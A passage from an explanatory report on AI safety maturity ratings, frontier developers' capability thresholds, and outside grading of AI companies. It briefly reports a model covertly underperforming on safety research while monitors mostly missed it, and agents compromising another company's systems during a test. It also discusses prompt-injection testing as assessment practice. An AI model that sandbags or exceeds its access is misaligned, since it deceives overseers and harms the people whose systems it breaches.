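| E4 | Published tests that anyone can re-run | 0.95 |
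| E5a | Tests in the assessor's own sandbox (an isolated environment) | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

Code evidence scores 0.90 instead of 0.70 for three properties that no test run could show, such as having a way to report security problems.

The score for a property is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit. An adequate approval step in the code, rated 2, scores 2/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47. A strong approval step that appears only in the documentation, rated 3, scores slightly more, at 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50. A developer can therefore gain points by describing safeguards that don't exist. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

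The overall score is a weighted average of the properties on a scale from 0 to 100. Properties count three times, twice or once, depending on how much harm a weakness in them could cause. Every 12.5 points earn a stripe, but three gates can hold the release at a lower level:

- Basics: the release gets 0 stripes if it scores below 1 on any of four properties. Its documentation must explain what it is for and how to run it, its tools need clear descriptions, and its code must contain no passwords or keys.
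- Safety: the release gets at most 1 stripe if any of six safety properties is below 2. They include limits on runs, control of consequential actions and the separation of untrusted text from instructions.
- Demonstration: the release gets at most 2 stripes until test runs have shown that its safety behaviours work. The developer's own runs allow up to 4 stripes, re-runnable tests or the assessor's sandbox up to 6, and independent tests all 7.

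The final level is either the level earned by the score or the lowest limit set by a gate, whichever is lower. In a worked example from Naik and colleagues, an invented agent scores 51.25, enough for four stripes, but the demonstration gate limits it to two because no test run has shown its safety behaviours. Even a release with the top rating on every property would score only about 71 on code evidence alone. That is enough for five stripes, but the same gate would still limit it to two.

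To demonstrate that an agent resists prompt injection, the tester must run at least 20 attacks that the developer hasn't seen, each at least five times. The agent fails if even one injected instruction triggers a consequential action.

### When the evidence is missing

AgentStripes gives no credit for a property that the evidence doesn't show, even if the developer built it, so a level is the minimum that the evidence supports. A careful developer with poor documentation could get a lower level than a less careful one whose safeguards are easy to find. Naik and colleagues accept this because they think maturity depends partly on whether others can find and check a safeguard.

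An absent safeguard gets a rating of 0, but one that the assessor couldn't check is treated differently. If a gate depends on something the assessor couldn't check, the result is a range, such as 1 to 2 stripes, with the lower figure as the headline result. If an unchecked property isn't part of a gate, the assessor normally leaves it out of the average but also reports a score that counts it as 0.

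Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public agents written mainly in Python. Three AI judges, all Claude models from Anthropic, rated each agent from a selection of its code and documentation. The judges had to support their ratings with quotations, which software checked against the files. Nobody ran the agents for these ratings, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed, although the releases included them.

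A second set of judges who saw the same material gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level as the first set had. In another comparison, on 22 agents, both the judges and most of the file selections changed, and the levels matched for only 11, which is no better than chance.

The weights affected the final levels much less than the gates did. Naik and colleagues varied the weights, evidence credits and points per stripe at random 2,000 times, and no variation changed the final level of more than one agent. Lowering the safety gate's threshold from 2 to 1 would have changed the levels of 13 of the 30 agents. The researchers had set that threshold by their own judgement, without outside experts or data on harm. They also revised the rules after seeing early results on the same 30 agents, so the trial can't show how well the thresholds would work on new ones.

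### Self-rating or an outside assessor

The same maturity model can serve as a private planning tool or as a way to compare organisations. ISO/IEC 33002 (ISO/IEC, 2015), which sets requirements for carrying out process assessments, is meant for both uses. Self-rating is quick (SANS's questionnaire takes about ten minutes), and the people doing it know the organisation well. A company that wants to find its own gaps has little reason to inflate its score, but it has more reason to do so when it shows the result to customers or regulators.

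An outside assessor has less reason to inflate the score but can rate only what they see. In the AgentStripes trial, even judges with no stake in the outcome disagreed when they saw different files. The AgentStripes reporting rules partly address these problems. Developers may rate their own agents, but the report must identify the rater as the developer, an organisation adopting the agent, or a third party independent of both. It must also give the range of possible levels and the share of ratings at each grade of evidence. If the developer disputes a rating, the report must include the dispute and the response.

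Ratings also go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance considers it reasonable to reassess a security programme once a year. An AgentStripes level applies to a single version of an agent and lapses when the developer releases a new one. Test evidence can lapse even earlier if it depends on an AI model accessed through an outside provider, because the provider may change the model without any change to the agent's code.

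## Does a higher maturity level mean safer AI?

There is no direct evidence that a higher maturity level makes AI safer, and no published study appears to compare AI maturity ratings with incidents or test results. The case for AI therefore rests on an argument about how good practices prevent harm, and on an analogy with ordinary software, where organisations at higher maturity levels seem to deliver products with fewer and less severe defects. Much of the software evidence, however, comes from people's opinions of their own employers or from a single firm.

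### From better practices to fewer harms

In theory, higher maturity makes AI safer because a company at a higher level tests its systems more thoroughly, watches them more closely and knows what to do in an incident. It therefore catches and fixes more problems before they hurt anyone. If nothing else changes, this should reduce harm.

Any of these steps can fail. Staff may skip the tests when a deadline is close, the tests may find common faults but miss dangerous ones, or managers may release the system anyway. The AI models being tested also usually change. Suppose a developer's current model has 100 dangerous flaws and its tests catch half of them, which leaves 50. The developer then moves up a maturity level and catches 80%, but its next model is more powerful and has 300 such flaws, so 60 remain and the risk is higher than before.

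To test whether a higher maturity level means safer AI, a researcher would rate many companies, wait a few years and compare the safety records of those with similar products. If the higher-rated companies had better records, the rating would have predictive validity. Even then, good management might explain both the high ratings and the better records. To rule that out, the researcher would have to choose at random which companies went through an improvement programme.

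Choosing what to count is also hard. Companies' own incident records are misleading because mature companies look harder for incidents. A company that has 50 incidents and notices 40 will have a worse record than one that has 100 and notices 5. A fairer test would be to have outsiders plant known faults in each company's systems and count how many its staff and monitors catch.

### The evidence from software

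The Software Engineering Institute collected some of the early evidence on its own Capability Maturity Model (CMM). *After the Appraisal* (Goldenson and Herbsleb, 1995) reports a survey of 138 managers and developers whose organisations had gone through a CMM appraisal in 1992 or 1993. At level 3, 80% of respondents said their organisation's ability to meet schedules was good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. Almost two-thirds of those at level 3 called their product quality excellent, compared with 8% at level 1. Customer satisfaction dipped at level 2, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

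The same people estimated their organisation's current level and its performance, so an enthusiast for the CMM could have exaggerated both. Everyone who reported level 3 worked for a government contractor, although the difference between levels 1 and 2 also appeared in other sectors. The survey also left out organisations that had never had an appraisal.

Individual companies reported large savings. El Emam and Briand (1997), who reviewed the published evidence, describe a Raytheon software laboratory that spent $1 million a year on improvement and cut rework from 41% of project costs to 11%. Such cases show that large savings are possible, but companies choose whether to publish their results, and Goldenson and Herbsleb suspected that successful companies were more eager to do so. El Emam and Briand also describe a study that used records of past US Air Force contracts instead of opinions.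 Projects at higher maturity levels generally came closer to their planned cost and schedule.

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Higher maturity was associated with higher quality but took extra effort. Better quality saved more effort than this, so the products took less time and effort overall. An earlier paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), also studied 30 products and estimated that a 1% improvement in quality cut development time by 0.45% and effort by 0.61%. Each round of process improvement raised quality by less than the one before.

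For safety, the severity of defects matters more than their number. Hewlett-Packard cut its defects per unit of software to a sixth over nine years, but its critical and serious defects fell only to two-fifths of their earlier level. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) cites this case and then tests whether the CMM does better at reducing severe defects. It analyses 7,545 defects in an inventory system that one firm built over 20 years, while the firm rose from level 1 to level 5. Outside teams assessed the firm's level, and the firm and its customer checked each other's records of defects.

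As the firm's level rose, a smaller share of its defects were severe, meaning that they crashed the system or broke an important function. Near the average, one more level went with a drop of about 14 percentage points in the chance that a defect in the finished system was severe. For defects found before the customer accepted the software, the drop was only about 3 points, and it depended heavily on the project:

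| Type of project | Estimated share of pre-acceptance defects that were severe, level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 61% | 60% |
| High complexity | 66% | 45% |
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

When the customer's requirements were ambiguous, the maturity level made little difference to the severity of early defects, since a disciplined process is less useful when it is unclear what the software should do.

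This is the most relevant of the software studies, but it covers one system at one firm. The researchers checked whether team size, experience or turnover could explain the result and found no significant effect. Other changes over the 20 years, such as better testing tools, may still account for part of the improvement.

### The early critics

Bollinger and McGowan (1991), in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, objected to the way the Pentagon graded software contractors. In a 2009 update, they recalled that evaluators based a company's maturity level on 85 yes-or-no questions, which they called "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar the company from federal contracts. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied that the Software Engineering Institute told evaluators not to base their contract recommendations on the maturity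 level.

James Bach, a process specialist at the software company Borland, pointed out in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994) that innovative companies such as Microsoft and Borland operated at level 1. IBM scored high, yet it had mishandled a major air traffic control project for the US government. Bach also argued that the CMM's success stories might only show that any group of people who work together on a problem will make progress. To show that the CMM itself helped, researchers would have to compare it with other approaches.

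Bill Curtis, who co-wrote the CMM, answered him in *A Mature View of the CMM*. He noted that most of the PC software companies ever founded were already gone, and that the survivors were notorious for late and defective products, for which some disclaimed all responsibility. Curtis said he would like to run a controlled experiment, but few companies would volunteer for the control group.

Curtis wrote that IBM officials had admitted to bypassing many of the company's standard processes on the project to meet an unrealistic schedule. The processes themselves may not have been at fault, but a customer who relied on IBM's high maturity rating still got a failing project. A highly rated frontier developer could also bypass its processes when hurrying to release a model before its competitors.

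Curtis also said that the CMM was designed for established organisations whose customers expect reliable products on an agreed date, not for advanced research laboratories or start-ups. Frontier developers have such customers but are also research laboratories, so the software results may apply to only part of their work.

### When contracts depend on the level

Bach called the pursuit of a higher level instead of a better process "level envy". Curtis largely agreed. In the early 1990s he heard executives repeat the slogan "Level 5 by 1995!", and he warned that such targets turn an assessment into an audit with canned answers. Both the company and its improvement team want the higher rating, so neither wants the assessor to find problems.

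The temptation to mislead assessors depends on what the rating is for. In Goldenson and Herbsleb's survey, which covered appraisals that mainly guided internal improvement, only 6% of respondents said that participants had not been fully honest with the appraisal team. In evaluations for government contracts, some contractors coached their staff, offered unsuitable sample projects and gave deliberately vague or overly detailed answers. An AI developer could similarly show an assessor only its best-run product.

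The US government tried maturity levels again, this time for cybersecurity. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), officials designed the programme to protect the defence industry from cyberattacks. An interim rule took effect in November 2020, with a five-year phase-in. The model's five levels combined security practices with "maturity processes", and contractors needed certification from an outside assessor.

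A year later the department announced a simpler version. This version cut the five levels to three and removed the maturity processes, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC 2.0* (2021). It also let all contractors assess themselves, except those supporting the most sensitive programmes. Morrison Foerster's *Department of Defense Pivots on CMMC* reports that the department put the programme on hold until it had finished the new rules.

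The department had several reasons:

- **Unnecessary levels.** It had described levels 2 and 4 as mere transitions to the levels above them, according to JD Supra's *DoD Revamps Contractor Cybersecurity Requirements With CMMC 2.0*.
- **Existing standards.** The requirements for levels 1, 3 and 5 came from existing federal rules and guidance, but the programme had written those for levels 2 and 4 itself, as another JD Supra article notes.
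- **Cost.** The department wanted to reduce the burden on contractors. Critics had complained that the programme would penalise small businesses that couldn't afford to comply, according to FedScoop's *CMMC 2.0 to pare down cybersecurity requirements for contractors*.

None of these reasons showed whether companies at higher levels had fewer breaches, and the programme was too new to have produced such evidence. Once contracts depended on the result, the department kept the specific security requirements and dropped the maturity requirements. Intermediate levels help a company plan its next step, but a buyer mostly needs to know whether a supplier has the required protections.

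### Why AI is a harder case

Process improvement depends on feedback. A software company can trace thousands of defects to their causes and check whether a change reduced them. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so a frontier developer can only learn from smaller failures and hope the same measures would prevent larger ones. At Hewlett-Packard, the most serious defects fell much more slowly than the rest, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

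There are also few frontier developers to compare. If a researcher ranked six of them by maturity and by some measure of harm, the correlation between the rankings would have to be at least about 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement) to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The study would probably miss a moderate relationship. Researchers could get more data by comparing teams or model releases within each company, as Harter and colleagues did with software projects.

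Evidence from software development suggests that process discipline may also achieve less when requirements are unclear, and developers cannot write down in advance how a general-purpose model should behave in every situation. The parallel is loose, though. In the 2011 study, ambiguous requirements weakened the benefit of process discipline before customers accepted the software, but had no significant effect on the severity of defects found later.

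Mature procedures can also miss a new kind of failure. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed when a model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. An assessor who asked whether OpenAI monitored its models would still have found that it did.

Maturity models are slow to catch up with new discoveries. For example, the Pentagon proposed its cybersecurity certification in 2019 and published the final rule in October 2024. Frontier AI developers release many generations of models in five years, so a maturity level defined at the start of such a process could describe good practice for systems that nobody uses any more.

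### What a rating is still good for

The 1995 survey gives only limited support to the common complaint that maturity models reward paperwork. Among respondents, 84% disagreed that their processes had become more rigid and bureaucratic or that creative solutions had become harder to find. In commercial and government organisations, those at higher levels reported needing less paperwork to get approvals. These were again opinions from inside organisations that had chosen to improve, and 49% of respondents also reported a lot of disillusionment over the lack of progress.

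The better argument for maturity models is that they help a company find missing practices, even if they can't predict harm. Almost all respondents said their appraisal had accurately identified their organisation's major software problems, and over two-thirds said its findings had largely determined what they tried to improve. However, the CMM's list of practices was incomplete, and almost 40% thought it missed important areas.

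Some critics accept this use. In a 1999 postscript, Bach called the CMM "useful and benign" as a list of issues, and objected only to treating it as a philosophy of good engineering. Bamberger's *Essence of CMM* (1997) describes applying the model while ignoring its levels and ratings. By 2009, Bollinger and McGowan regarded CMMI, the CMM's successor, as the best available set of requirements for truly important software, though necessary but not sufficient.

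For AI, a low rating in one area is more useful than a high overall level. If a developer has no way to shut down a misbehaving agent, an assessor can see the problem without statistics on past disasters. The developer may have a good explanation, such as a safeguard it never documented, and the assessor can ask for a demonstration. A high rating shows that the assessor found the expected practices, but not how many dangerous problems those practices would miss.

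## Can the safety levels of different AI developers be compared?

Frontier developers publish their own levels, which grade their models' dangerous capabilities rather than the company's practices. The labels are a poor basis for comparison because each developer defines its own. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it much easier for an unskilled person to build a known biological weapon, while OpenAI rates the same ability High, one level lower. Comparing the definitions is more useful, though they differ on who the model would help, what tools that person already has, and what the developer must then do.

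### How four developers define their levels

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The framework used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which originally described both a model and the protections it needed. Since October 2024 the term has covered only the protections. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It sets no ASLs for future models, because Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid. Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for a set of protections already in place, including security controls and filters against dangerous requests.

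Anthropic now has four capability thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each, it sets out its own plans and, separately, recommends what the whole industry should do, which is to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry recommendations if its competitors don't. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

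OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, so it needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development. Preset scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

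The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. This rule first became relevant in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements but let other work continue, so development did not halt completely. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The framework's 2025 text doesn't set a standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders can't use it to check the new ones.

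Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives a mitigation approach and recommended security for each level. Before general release, an internal governance body must accept the case that the model is safe enough. Every level has "Critical" in its name, so the word doesn't mark the top of a scale as it does at OpenAI.

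Microsoft rates each tracked capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk, using written descriptions instead of numerical cut-offs. A model at high or critical risk needs further review and mitigation before release, and senior executives make the final decision.

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings describe how dangerous a model is, while Anthropic's ASL-3 describes a set of protections. Anthropic could therefore accurately apply ASL-3 to a harmless model, which OpenAI could not truthfully rate High.

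### What the frameworks share

The frameworks have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared twelve of them:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how the model is deployed | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 |
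| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Rules on when or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to elicit the model's full capabilities | 7 |

The most common risks in these policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so their models have no level to compare.

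METR's counts date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It may pause in other cases, but the policy doesn't require it to.

### The thresholds for biological weapons

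All four companies have a threshold for helping non-experts. The Google DeepMind wording below is from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), as quoted by METR.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | High: meaningful help for novices to create a known threat | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at a severe scale | High: meaningful help for a medium-skilled person with a known threat. Critical: much lower barriers for a low-skilled person |
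| Baseline | None stated | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | None stated for these two levels |
| Evidence | A reasoned case, with no fixed list of tests | Automated tests, then expert studies if needed | Early-warning tests and a broader risk assessment | An in-depth assessment against written descriptions |
| Margin for uncertainty | No fixed margin | Treats a test result as the least the model can do | Some mitigations begin before a model reaches the level | No fixed margin |
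| What follows | At least ASL-3 protections | Stronger security, and misuse safeguards before outside release | Mitigations and a recommended security level | Further review and mitigation before release |

Developers' thresholds can also assume different levels of skill even when their wording is similar. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. Microsoft gives a similar education as its example of a *medium*-skilled person. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, sets its threshold at someone with only introductory experience of biology.

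The companies differ more over new weapons, where the same discovery about a model could stop its development at OpenAI but lead to wider filtering at Anthropic. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's policy is then to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. The resulting weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline is the best AI of 2023. If a model meets this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

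### One test result under four frameworks

Suppose a developer divides 120 biology graduates into three groups of 40 and asks each person to grow a harmless virus, as a substitute for one step in making a weapon. Four people (10%) succeed with only the tools of 2021, 10 (25%) with the best AI models of 2023, and 12 (30%) with the developer's new model.

The new model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points compared with the tools of 2021. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 37 points. Compared with the AI of 2023, the gain is only 5 points, with an interval from about −15 to +25, so it is unclear whether the new model improves the success rate over that AI.

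- **OpenAI** would use the 2021 baseline. Its advisers could well rate the model High, and it would then need safeguards against misuse before outside release.
- **Google DeepMind** would also start from the gain of 20 points, but it would have to estimate the added harm. Suppose a weapon needs one more step, at which 1% of people succeed with or without AI. The chance of completing both steps rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. If each success kills 10,000 people, ten attempts a year would mean 200 more expected deaths a year, while one attempt a decade would mean 2. The assumed number of attempts could decide whether the model reaches the level.
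- **Microsoft** would probably count the graduates as medium-skilled and rate the model High. If people with no scientific training then did equally well, it could move up to Critical. At OpenAI it would still be High.
- **Anthropic** states no baseline for this threshold, so its experts could argue for either comparison. They would also have to judge whether success at one step shows that someone could make and use a weapon. The answer might change little in practice, because Anthropic already plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them.

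The example assumes that all four companies accept the same experiment. In reality, they also run different tests, which makes their results even harder to compare.

### When a developer can't rule out a danger

Small studies like this one often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations. An OpenAI rating of High can therefore mean either that a model has the dangerous capability or that OpenAI couldn't rule it out.

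Developers don't always resolve doubt in this way. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged in its log of policy changes that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore still published a report on the risk of sabotage, a precaution that a comparison of levels alone would miss.

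### How the levels change over time

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company wouldn't follow. GovAI also thought that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

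Smaller edits can also change what a level means. Eight days before Anthropic first used ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such people stealing a model. It has also changed the threshold for more advanced weapons. In 2025 the threshold concerned help for state programmes with moderate resources, and it included nuclear and radiological weapons. It now covers only chemical and biological weapons and depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts.

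OpenAI removed the low and medium levels from its framework in April 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. It had earlier rated its o1-preview model a medium risk, which has no equivalent on the current scale. It also dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats into a category for further research. OpenAI announced another revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the Astra findings and after its agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it rated Astra Critical under the existing version.

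OpenAI now has a second scale. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, sorts models into three tiers. For biological weapons, tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. However, the threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

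Competitors' behaviour can change the requirements even when the text stays the same. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company.

### Why developers keep their own thresholds

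Developers argue that the science is too young for a fixed common scale. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because they could miss new risks or trigger alarms too early, and because its best tests kept changing. It also found that testing every three months led its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. Microsoft likewise prefers written descriptions to fixed scores because descriptions can be adapted to different models and settings.

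Separate frameworks also let companies try different approaches and copy what works. OpenAI borrowed Anthropic's idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track.

These are good reasons to keep test methods flexible, but weaker reasons to use different definitions. Developers could agree on what counts as a novice, or on a baseline year, and still improve their tests every few months. Anthropic accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

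## How do outside graders score frontier developers?

Two non-profits regularly grade frontier developers. SaferAI works on AI risk management, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Both give low marks. The highest were 34% in SaferAI's study and a C+ in the institute's latest index. They agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead but disagree about Google DeepMind, including the quality of its safety framework. Both rely mostly on what companies publish, so their grades are better evidence of a company's promises and openness than of what it does every day.

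### SaferAI's 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Only five of the twelve are among the leaders in model capabilities. The criteria come from an earlier paper, partly by the same researchers, that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices.

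The 65 criteria fall into four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: whether the company covers known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would trigger which safeguards.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards themselves, the evidence that they work, and continued monitoring.
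- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the company and what it tells the public.

Some criteria within a group count much more than others. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed some of the weights in an evidence sheet that used SaferAI's structure. Good coverage of known risks counted for 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5% of the total. The expertise of the staff who look for unknown risks counted for 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 1%.

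For each criterion, a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the criterion, and 50% means that it gives decent information with important gaps. A commitment worded as "we will" earns more than one worded as "we may consider". The descriptions of the higher scores refer to how thorough or mature the implementation appears, although the raters read only the frameworks.

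One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This helps keep the scores consistent between companies, but because the checkers started from a colleague's scores, their agreement doesn't show how closely raters working separately would have agreed. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can dispute any of them.

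| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
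| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

G42's third place comes with a conflict of interest, which the paper discloses: SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

These scores describe the frameworks of 2025. Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings that July.

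### The weakest areas

Across the industry, companies score lowest on the risk analysis criteria. No company states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what chance of it would be acceptable, so it scored 10% on that criterion. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them.

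Nine of the twelve scored 0 on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. Measures against losing control of an AI system had a median score of 6%, because the frameworks mostly describe research plans. All twelve scored 0 on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a score for a hypothetical company that matched the best framework on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. (The abstract gives 51%, but the four group scores in the results average 54%.) The company would have measures such as OpenAI's safety advisory group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and G42's yearly external audits.

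The largest gap between this combined score and the median is in governance, where companies could borrow audits and risk committees from banking or aviation. In risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39%, possibly because nobody has yet developed good methods.

The 54% may be harder to reach than it looks. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers got the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

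### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, and rewards for people who report flaws.
- Current harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
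- Safety frameworks (4): SaferAI's four groups of criteria.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): technical transparency, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts graded against fixed descriptions, so companies didn't compete for a limited number of good grades. For instance, an A for current harms requires no meaningful safety failures.

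Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
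| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F |

Existential safety is the weakest domain. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit safety strategy and earned their grades there through research and support for outside researchers.

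### How the grades have moved

In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared in a summer edition and, five months later, a Future of Life Institute winter edition. Overall scores have changed little at the top since then:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
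| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
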